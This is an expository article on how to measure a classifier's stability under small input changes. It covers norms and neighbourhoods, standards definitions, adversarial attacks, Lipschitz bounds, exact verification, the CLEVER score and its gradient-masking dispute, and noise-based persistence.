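# Measuring how stable a model's output is under small input changes, from classifiers to language models

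## The choices that define a stability measure

A stability measure quantifies how much a trained model's output changes when its input changes slightly. If an image classifier labels a photo "car", a stability measure should show how easily camera noise or deliberate tampering could change that label to "airplane". Stability measures help people compare models and decide which predictions to rely on. They also have a legal use, because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. However, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for deciding whether a system is robust.

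Tamponi and colleagues start from the common intuition that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, but they find it too abstract to use. Computing anything from it requires deciding what counts as a small change and which output matters. Different sensible choices can lead to very different conclusions about the same model's robustness.

### What a classifier computes

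A classifier is a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a vector x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. From x the model computes one score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit doesn't change them.

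The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. On the boundary, two or more classes tie for the highest score. Argmax, which picks the highest-scoring class, therefore returns more than one class there, as Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues note in *Persistent Classification* (2024).

A perturbation δ is a change to the input, and a norm is a way to measure its length. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has ℓ∞ length 0.1 and ℓ2 length 2.8, while changing one pixel by 0.5 has length 0.5 under both.

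The gradient of an output is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its ℓ2 length is the rate of increase in that direction. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs, so a small input change δ changes the outputs by roughly Jδ.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q by summing p_i ln(p_i/q_i) over all outcomes i. It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows when q gives little probability to an outcome that is likely under p. The result depends on the order of the distributions. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5) the divergence is 0.37, and swapping them gives 0.51.

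### Which inputs count as close

Anyone who builds a stability measure has to choose which perturbed inputs count as close to the original, what counts as a change in the output, and how to summarise many changes in one number.

The neighbourhood of an input x is the set of inputs that count as close to it. For numerical data this is usually a ball, all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, which requires choosing a norm and a radius ε. A stability measure needs some notion of size to distinguish sturdy predictions from fragile ones. The logical framework of *Robust Classification in ML* (2026) has none, since it defines a classification as robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, however small. With continuous logits, every input off the decision boundary meets that definition, no matter how close to the boundary it is.

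A stability measure can also use a set of perturbations that isn't a ball. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, gives the example of all rotations of a car photo by up to 5 degrees. Rotation can change many pixels by a lot while leaving the picture obviously a car. Bell and colleagues use Gaussian noise around the input, which makes larger perturbations rarer but sets no maximum size.

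The right neighbourhood depends on what the model is for. Tamponi and colleagues observe that protection against deliberate attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. A model that reads CT scans may need to withstand a change of scanner or radiation dose. Sentences have no ready-made ε, which is one reason text needs its own definitions.

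### What counts as a change in output

Watching only the predicted class is the simplest option, and it is crude. A fall in the top probability from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves the label alone, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem flips it. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four conditions, each of which has to hold for every x′ within ε of the original:

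- The predicted class is the correct one.
- The probability of the correct class stays above a threshold η. With η above 0.5 this guarantees the first condition.
- The outputs move by at most a fixed distance δ.
- The outputs move by at most L times the distance that the input moved. This is a Lipschitz condition, and L is the Lipschitz constant.

The ratio condition is strictly stronger than the fixed-distance one. If the output never moves more than L times as far as the input, then it never moves more than Lε within the ball. The converse fails because an output that stays within a fixed allowance δ can still jump right next to x, where the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

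To see how much this matters in practice, Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. They used Marabou, a verification program, to measure the percentage of test images for which each condition holds throughout the ball. The table gives their results for a network trained in the ordinary way and for one whose training also penalised violations of the ratio condition.

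| Condition | Ordinary training | Training for the ratio condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted class is correct | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Outputs move by at most δ | 0.5% | 100.0% |
| Outputs move by at most L times the input's movement | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second network is stable on all of the images, a third of them or none, depending on the row. These percentages also depend on the values of ε, δ and L, not only on the network. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) attributes the variety of definitions in the field mostly to differences in what people want robustness to capture, and that seems right here. The third row might be useful to somebody who feeds the probabilities into a further calculation, but not to somebody who acts only on the label.

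### How to summarise the changes

Once the neighbourhood and the output are fixed, the evaluator must still choose how to summarise the results for many perturbed inputs in one number. A worst-case measure depends on the most damaging perturbation in the neighbourhood. An evaluator can establish the worst case by proof, as Marabou does, or look for it by searching for an adversarial example. Another option is to measure the share of random perturbations that leave the output unchanged. Bell and colleagues do this with (γ, σ)-stability, which an input has if Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ leaves its predicted class unchanged with probability at least γ.

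These two summaries can differ greatly. When Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the ball, the fixed-distance condition held at 100% of them and the probability condition at more than 98%. But on the ordinarily trained network, the verifier confirmed the fixed-distance condition for only 0.5% of images. With hundreds of input dimensions, the bad inputs can occupy so small a fraction of the ball that random draws never land on them. Training can also make the two summaries diverge. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding random perturbations during training improves the random-case score but leaves worst-case robustness near zero.

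Casadio and colleagues call the high scores from random sampling deceptive. Bell and colleagues consider insensitivity to rare counterexamples an advantage, because the score then reflects the broad shape of the region around an input rather than one thin spike of another class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, similarly describes training against the worst case as overly conservative. The disagreement is largely about which threat the model faces. A bad input that random noise would almost never hit is still a serious problem if an attacker can choose the perturbation, but mostly not if the only danger is sensor noise.

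The remaining option is to measure the rate of change at the input itself, using the gradient or the Jacobian. This requires no radius, because a derivative describes perturbations in the limit of zero size. How well it describes a perturbation of realistic size depends on how much the function curves between the original and perturbed inputs. A Lipschitz constant avoids this problem by bounding the rate of change over a whole region. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) uses the constant this way, since a small one strictly limits how far the outputs can move under a given perturbation.

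Measures also differ in what they hold fixed. ISO/IEC distinguishes a closed question ("is the variation under this threshold?") from an open one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). A measure that answers the closed question fixes the input neighbourhood and tests how much the output varies within it. One that answers the open question fixes the tolerable output change and finds how far the input can move. The result is an input distance, so a larger number means more stability, whereas a larger rate of change means less.

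In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) perturb a whole dataset rather than a single image, changing both the values in its examples and the weight each example carries. They measure stability by the smallest perturbation that raises the model's average loss, its penalty for wrong predictions, to a preset threshold.

### Stability without accuracy

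A classifier that answers "car" to every input is perfectly stable under any choice of norm, radius or summary, because no perturbation changes its output. It is also useless. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that such a classifier's accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier is unstable near the points where the true label changes. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, for any radius, any classifier on real-valued features that predicts more than one class is unstable at some input. On a straight line between two inputs with different predictions, the prediction must switch somewhere, and an input close enough to the switch has a differently classified neighbour within that radius. Instability somewhere in the input space is therefore not a defect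 in itself. Its importance depends on whether it occurs at inputs the model will actually receive and whether the correct answer changes there too.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) makes the conflict precise with two notions of error. Both check the model's label for every input in the ball, but the first compares it with the true label of the centre, and the second with the input's own true label. When the ball covers the whole space, a constant classifier is the best possible under the first notion, while the true labelling is still the best under the second.

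One response is to build correctness into the definition. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) calls a classifier astute at an input if its prediction there is correct and stays the same throughout a ball of radius r. High astuteness is not out of reach in principle. If examples of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, then by a theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) some classifier is astute at radius r on all of them. (The theorem gives no guarantee that ordinary training finds it.)

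Casadio and colleagues prefer to measure stability separately from correctness, by comparing the perturbed output with the model's own original output. Comparing it with the correct label would mix the two, because a stable but wrong prediction would count as unstable. Their approach also works on unlabelled data. However, a stability score doesn't measure how accurate the model is, so it needs an accuracy figure beside it.

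### Stability of a training algorithm

In learning theory, "stability" usually describes how much a training procedure's resulting model changes when the training set changes. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the resulting model's loss on any input by at most a small amount. *PRBench* (2025) covers both this sense and stability under input changes. It measures how often predictions remain correct under random input perturbations, and uses uniform algorithmic stability to analyse how well the training methods generalise to new data. In Hamza's software package *Stability and Robustness Evaluation for Machine Learning Models*, the "Stability Index" measures agreement across training runs or resamples, and the score for small input perturbations is called robustness.

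### The ISO/IEC and OECD definitions

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, which ties it to accuracy or some other measure of success. Part 2 defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. Neither of the Part 2 definitions mentions correctness, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is as stable as a network can be.

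The two terms look like opposites, but a note in ISO/IEC's Part 2 confuses them. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the input change is informative, which contradicts the definition just above it. "Less" should presumably be "more".

The rules that Part 2 attaches to the definition are more useful. A stability criterion must hold across a whole domain of inputs, not just on a set of examples, and whoever states it must specify the domain, the output range and the expected property. A comparison of two networks is accurate only if they perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective for both. Because Part 2 is about formal proof, it in effect summarizes stability by the worst case.

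The draft of Part 3, dated 8 December 2025, covers statistical tests and defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input" (ISO/IEC, 2025). One suggested test swaps neighbouring characters in a text and checks whether the output changes. The score is the percentage of test cases that fail. The series therefore includes both a worst-case summary and one based on the share of cases that fail. The definition of sensitivity also changes, from how much the output varies to, in part, an ability to keep outputs within a certain range.

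An entry in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online list kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines stability as, for example, "the stability of the prediction and predicted probabilities under natural perturbation of the input". This is circular because it defines stability as a kind of stability. The wording comes from the description of Google Research's software library *Robustness Metrics*, where it only labels one of three groups of metrics. The other two cover generalisation to unfamiliar data and the quality of the model's uncertainty estimates. The entry is more specific than ISO/IEC's definition because it covers probabilities as well as labels and limits the perturbations to natural ones, which excludes adversarial examples. It doesn't specify the size of the perturbations or how to summarise the results. The OECD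 states that it does not vet or endorse the entries.

### Two classifiers to compare

A logistic classifier is small enough to work through by hand. It has two classes and a single logit, z(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same as softmax with the second class's logit fixed at zero. The classifier predicts the first class when z is positive and the second when z is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where z = 0.

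Suppose classifier A has a weight vector of ℓ2 length 5 and classifier B has one of length 0.5. The constant b in each classifier is chosen so that both give an input x₀ a probability of 0.9 for the first class. The logit at x₀ is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197 in both, so A and B assign x₀ the same label with the same confidence.

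## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction

The minimal distortion of an input is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted class, or equivalently the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Measuring it requires choosing a norm but not a radius, because the radius is what is being measured. Minimal distortion describes only the worst direction, and random noise usually has to be much larger to change the prediction.

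### The distance to a linear boundary

In a logistic classifier, a perturbation δ changes the logit from z to z + w·δ. If z is positive, the prediction switches once w·δ falls to −z. Among all perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one that points directly against w lowers the logit most, by ‖w‖ for every unit of length. The distance to the boundary is therefore

|z| / ‖w‖

Classifiers A and B both have a logit of 2.197 at x₀, so the distance to the decision boundary is 2.197/5 ≈ 0.44 for A and 2.197/0.5 ≈ 4.39 for B. The two are equally confident at x₀, but changing B's prediction takes a perturbation ten times as large.

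With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the predicted class. If f_c is the logit of the predicted class and f_j that of a rival, the distance to their shared boundary is (f_c − f_j)/‖w_c − w_j‖, and the minimal distortion is the smallest of these distances. A less likely class can have a nearer boundary than the second most likely class if the gap between its logit and f_c shrinks faster as the input changes.

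Deep networks have curved boundaries, for which no such formula exists. Evaluators can look for an upper bound on the minimal distortion, a lower bound, or, with much more computation, the exact value. To see how these differ, take a classifier with a single input x and the logit z(x) = x² − 1, and start at x = 3. The logit there is 8 and the nearest boundary point is x = 1, so the minimal distortion is 2.

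### Upper bounds from attacks

Attacks, the algorithms that search for adversarial examples, give upper bounds on the minimal distortion, because it can be no larger than any perturbation that changes the prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the linear formula into an attack on deep networks by applying it repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point.
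2. Pretend that the network is linear, with those gradients as its weights. For each rival class, divide the gap between the logits by the length of the difference between the gradients.
3. Step to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries.
4. If the predicted class hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.
5. Add up the steps and lengthen the total by 2%.

In the toy example, DeepFool moves from 3 to 1.67, then 1.13, then 1.008, approaching the boundary without crossing it. The extra 2% then pushes the result across. With the opposite curvature, DeepFool overshoots. If the logit is 4 − x² and the search starts at x = 1, the boundary is at 2, but the first step lands on 2.5 and the search ends there. DeepFool then returns a perturbation of about 1.5, when the true distance is 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

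DeepFool still found much smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Measured with the older method, the network would have seemed about 25 times as stable as it did with DeepFool.

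Attacks have become stronger since, but they still give only upper bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a framework that scores an attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues use this score to build ensembles of attacks. They run several attacks on each input, keep the smallest successful perturbation, and divide a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) among the attacks so that few go to redundant ones.

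They compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, a widely used fixed sequence of four attacks, on 13 defended image classifiers. Under the ℓ2 norm, an ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under ℓ∞, the ensembles did so on 10 of 13. The scores are relative to the best result from the whole pool of attacks, so even when an ensemble scores perfectly, the true minimum perturbation may be smaller by an unknown amount.

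Scionis and colleagues also show that when evaluators test at one fixed radius, as AutoAttack does, the ranking of defences can depend on the radius they choose. When they moved the radius away from the one that a public benchmark uses, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Estimating each input's minimal distortion covers all radii at once.

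### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

An attack may fail because it is weak, so guaranteeing that no adversarial example exists within some distance requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived one from the Lipschitz constant of the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c is the score of the predicted class and f_j is the score of another class. The prediction cannot switch to class j while g is positive.

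Moving from x to x + δ changes the margin by the sum of its slopes along the way:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt

By Hölder's inequality, the product inside the integral can't be larger in size than ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm pairs with itself, while ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. Let L be the largest value of ‖∇g‖_q anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. For every δ in that ball,

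g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖_p

The margin therefore stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is below both g(x)/L and R. The evaluator computes this bound for every rival class, keeps the smallest, and may choose the R that gives the largest guaranteed radius.

For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the true distance, 0.44 for A and 4.39 for B. In the toy example, the slope of x² − 1 is 2x, and its largest value within R of x = 3 is 2(3 + R). The best choice is R = 1, which gives L = 8 and a guaranteed distance of 8/8 = 1, half the true distance. The bound is loose because the steepest slope in the ball is at x = 4, on the side away from the boundary.

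A global Lipschitz constant would give an even weaker guarantee. The slope of x² − 1 grows without limit, so a global bound guarantees no minimum distance at all. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, and a global constant depends only on the steep parts. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which made the guaranteed distance up to eight times larger.

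Finding L is the hard part, because it requires maximising over a ball in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a usable bound for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation required rises rapidly with more layers.

### Exact verification

Many networks consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear over any set of inputs that turn on the same units, so finding the nearest point on the decision boundary within that set is easy. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so verifiers split the problem into cases and use bounds to discard many cases at a time. They normally check whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε of the input, and repeating the check with different values of ε narrows down the minimal distortion.

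*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early solver of this kind and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Some checks took days and some never finished. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, it found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

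*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used verification to test whether adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, makes the network more robust. Existing attacks failed against networks trained this way, but better attacks might have succeeded. On small networks, the exact distances to the nearest adversarial examples showed that adversarial training did increase robustness.

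The best source on current verifiers is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). A verifier solves a task by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table gives the best result on each of several tasks, leaving out one disputed score on the vision transformers.

| Networks | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
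| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons each | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Medium-sized image classifier, 200 classes | 178 of 200 |
| Two medium-sized image classifiers, 100 classes | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 123 of 200 |
| Six classifiers trained to be verifiable, difficult cases | 38 of 60 |

The ACAS Xu checks that once took days now finish within a 116-second limit. Difficulty depends on the perturbation as well as the network, so the table doesn't show that verifiers can handle any network with 138 million parameters. The VGG16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, proposed the task sets in the third, fourth and fifth rows and left out images that a simpler method could already verify. Those rows therefore understate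 how often a verifier succeeds on an ordinary image. Kaulen drew the last row from a set of 60,000 tasks. With 1,000 seconds for each task in the full set, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994.

The disputed score is from ACT, a tool that reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. The task set contained almost no images with known adversarial examples, so an unsound verifier could have scored equally well. ACT was also penalised for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tasks, so α,β-CROWN's score of 123 is a safer guide. The transformers in these tasks have only two or three layers. The competition's safeNLP tasks involve text, but their network is a two-layer classifier that reads 30 numbers summarising a sentence, which is very far from a model that writes text.

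### CLEVER

In 2018, verifiers could not handle networks large enough for ordinary photographs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score for networks of that size called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It uses Hein and Andriushchenko's formula but estimates the Lipschitz constant L from samples.

For an input x₀ and a rival class j, the procedure draws 1,024 random points from a ball around x₀, computes the gradient of the margin at each, and records the largest gradient norm. It repeats this for 500 batches, which makes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. The largest sampled value would almost always fall short of the true maximum, so Weng and colleagues extrapolate using extreme value theory. Under mild conditions, the maximum of a large batch of random values follows one of three families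 of distributions. Gradient norms in the ball have a finite maximum, which suggests the reverse Weibull family:

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

Here G(y) is the probability that a batch maximum is at most y, b and c set the spread and shape, and a is the largest possible value. Fitting the curve to the 500 batch maxima gives an estimate of a, which replaces L. The CLEVER score is g(x₀)/a, capped at the radius of the ball. For an untargeted score, which allows a switch to any class, the procedure takes the minimum score over all rival classes.

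Weng and colleagues found that the reverse Weibull curve fitted the batch maxima well for nearly all images. The good fit is weaker support than it looks, because a steep region that no sample hit would not affect it. They also compared the scores with distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), one of the strongest at the time. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.072, below the average CW distance of 0.195, as expected for a lower and an upper bound.

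Other results show that the score is not always a true lower bound. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, had a score greater than the length of a perturbation that CW had found. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. But for a one-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the second most likely class as the target, they report an average score of 0.599 and an average CW distance of 0.262.

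A comparison with exact values is possible on networks small enough for *Reluplex*. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images on one such network:

| Target class | Proven lower bound | CLEVER | Exact | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second most likely | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Random | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
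| Least likely | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 |

Here CLEVER's estimate was a little over half the exact distance. CLEVER can therefore work as a rough estimate, but the Inception-v3 and CIFAR-10 results show that it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

### The dispute over gradient masking

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that gradient masking can make the estimate far too large. When gradients are masked, adversarial examples still exist, but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. The gradients may be tiny or very noisy, or they may point the wrong way.

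His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of any fragile network, rounding each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. Rounding this fine hardly changes the image, so the network remains fragile. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant, and the score rises to its cap.

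CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase function isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. Narrower ramps are steeper, so the true Lipschitz constant grows as the chance of sampling a point on one shrinks.

He argued that the same thing can happen by accident. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can saturate so far that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

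Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and that its random samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. For staircases and similar layers, they borrowed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real layer in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the layer passed its input through unchanged. This requires access to the model's weights and gradients (white-box access), and they consider CLEVER a tool for designers who have it.

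A test on 100 ImageNet photos with a 121-layer network checked whether masking wrongly raises the CLEVER score, making a network look more robust than it is. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 for the plain network to 0.102 with a masking layer that cut the colour depth from eight bits to three, and to 0.115 with one that applied JPEG compression.

The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for when he suggested that a user who knew of the staircase could remove it. His point about silent failures still holds. Using logits doesn't prevent saturation in units deeper inside the network, and random sampling misses the narrow ramps. BPDA also requires someone to identify the layer to replace, which is difficult if the masking arose during training and isn't implemented as a separate layer.

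### Telling a loose bound from a robust model

Suppose the proven lower bound for an image is 0.02 and the best attack needs a perturbation of 0.10. The model could be robust and the proof loose, or the model could be fragile and the attack weak. On the small network in the table above, most of the gap came from the loose proof, since the attack came within 6% of the exact distance and the proven bound was less than half of it.

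*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found similar gaps on MNIST, though only for ten images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the proven bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances found by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps. For networks trained to optimise a provable bound, the factor was below 1.5. So if a network wasn't trained this way, a low proven bound is only weak evidence that it is fragile.

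A large attack distance needs checks of its own:

- Give the attack more queries and try different attacks. If the distance keeps falling, it was not yet close to the minimum.
- Remove the limit on the perturbation's size. An attack that still fails is broken, since some input of another class always exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the fast gradient sign method fail in this way on some datasets.
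- Look for rounding, compression or saturated units, and repeat the attack with BPDA where it applies.
- Run an exact verifier on a sample of inputs if the network is small enough.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating gradient masking as a matter of degree and measuring it directly, much as validation accuracy is used to detect overfitting. Evaluators would then not have to design a new attack for every network they suspect of gradient masking.

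We can safely call one model more stable than another on a given input only if its lower bound on the smallest perturbation exceeds the other's upper bound. Comparing attack distances alone can rank the models wrongly, because the same attack may be close to optimal on one and weak on the other.

### Which norm to use

The norm can change the ranking even when every distance is exact. Classifier A has a weight vector of ℓ2 length 5, which could be a single weight of 5 or a hundred weights of 0.5. For a linear classifier, the distance in any norm is the logit divided by the length of w in the paired norm. With the logit still at 2.197, the distances are:

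| Norm of the perturbation | One weight of 5 | A hundred weights of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 0.44 | 4.39 |
| ℓ2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.44 | 0.044 |

The two versions are equally stable under ℓ2. The version with a hundred weights is ten times as stable as the other under ℓ1 but only a tenth as stable under ℓ∞, where changing all hundred inputs by a small amount counts as no larger a perturbation than changing one input by that amount.

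The ℓ∞ norm suits dense perturbations, which change the whole input slightly, such as a small error in every pixel. The ℓ1 norm, or ℓ0 (the number of values changed), suits sparse perturbations, which affect only a few values, such as dead pixels. The ℓ2 norm is a compromise, and is convenient because it measures ordinary distance. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model that resists dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones, so an evaluator who doesn't know which kind to expect should report results under at least one norm suited to each.

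None of these norms suits a camera shift or the rotation of a car photo, so it makes more sense to measure the movement itself, in metres or degrees. The 2026 competition included such a task. The best verifiers solved 99% of it, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

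## Estimating how much random noise a prediction survives

Minimal distortion depends on a single point of the decision boundary, the nearest one. A measure based on random noise depends on how much of the space around an input belongs to other classes. One such measure is the (γ, σ)-stability of Bell and colleagues, which an input x with predicted class C(x) has when

P[C(x + ε) = C(x)] ≥ γ, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

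The term ε adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value. For a fixed γ, the second measure, persistence, is the largest σ such that x is stable at that noise level and every smaller one.

Bell and colleagues mostly use γ = 0.7 and acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary. When they tried other values on two image sequences, the results barely changed on one but varied noticeably on the other.

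### Persistence at a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from x. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the prediction. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, and the prediction survives if the number is below d. The probability of this is Φ(d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Setting it equal to γ gives the persistence:

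σ* = d/Φ⁻¹(γ)

At γ = 0.7, the persistence is about 1.91d, so classifiers A and B, with boundaries 0.44 and 4.39 away from x₀, have persistences of 0.84 and 8.4. A stricter γ lowers the persistence to 0.78d at γ = 0.9 and 0.43d at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5 or below, the persistence is infinite, because at least half of the noisy inputs stay on the original side of a flat boundary, however large the noise.

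For a linear classifier, persistence is the ℓ2 distance multiplied by a constant. The version of A with one weight of 5 and the version with a hundred weights of 0.5 have the same persistence, although their ℓ∞ distances differ by a factor of ten.

The noise is far longer than d, the distance to the boundary. In n dimensions its typical length is σ√n, so for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, noise at the persistence level is about 106d long. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. An attack moves the input straight toward the boundary, so a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a perturbation a hundredth as long.

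*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same geometry in reverse, to calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must be −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while the noisy CIFAR-10 images are about 5.5 from the original.

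To see whether real networks behave like this, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate on each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction on most images. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than its noise results implied. So a strangely shaped boundary usually isn't needed to explain why adversarial examples are so close to the original images.

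The formula can still miss a nearby class. On one panda photo, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at a distance of 0.189, but an attack that could end in any other class succeeded at 0.024.

### Sampling and bisection

The stable fraction for a deep network is easy to estimate, though no formula gives it exactly. The evaluator draws N noise vectors, adds each to the input, runs the model and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. This needs only black-box access. The standard error of the estimate is √(γ(1 − γ)/N), where γ is the stable fraction. At γ = 0.7, it is about 0.046 with 100 samples and 0.014 with 1,000.

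Near the persistence of a flat boundary, raising σ by 1% lowers the stable fraction by only about 0.002, so standard errors of 0.046 and 0.014 in the fraction correspond to errors of roughly 25% and 8% in the estimated persistence. At γ = 0.9 these errors would be about 13% and 4%, because the fraction responds more strongly to σ there. But as γ approaches 1, the required number of samples grows without limit, since almost none of them leave the class.

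Bell and colleagues find the persistence by bisection:

1. Start with σ_min = 0.5 and σ_max = 1.5, and estimate the stable fraction at both.
2. Halve σ_min until its fraction is at least γ, and double σ_max until its fraction is at most γ.
3. Estimate the fraction at the midpoint.
4. If the fraction is within a chosen precision of γ, return the midpoint. Otherwise the midpoint replaces σ_min if the fraction is above γ, or σ_max if it is below.
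5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to a maximum number of steps.

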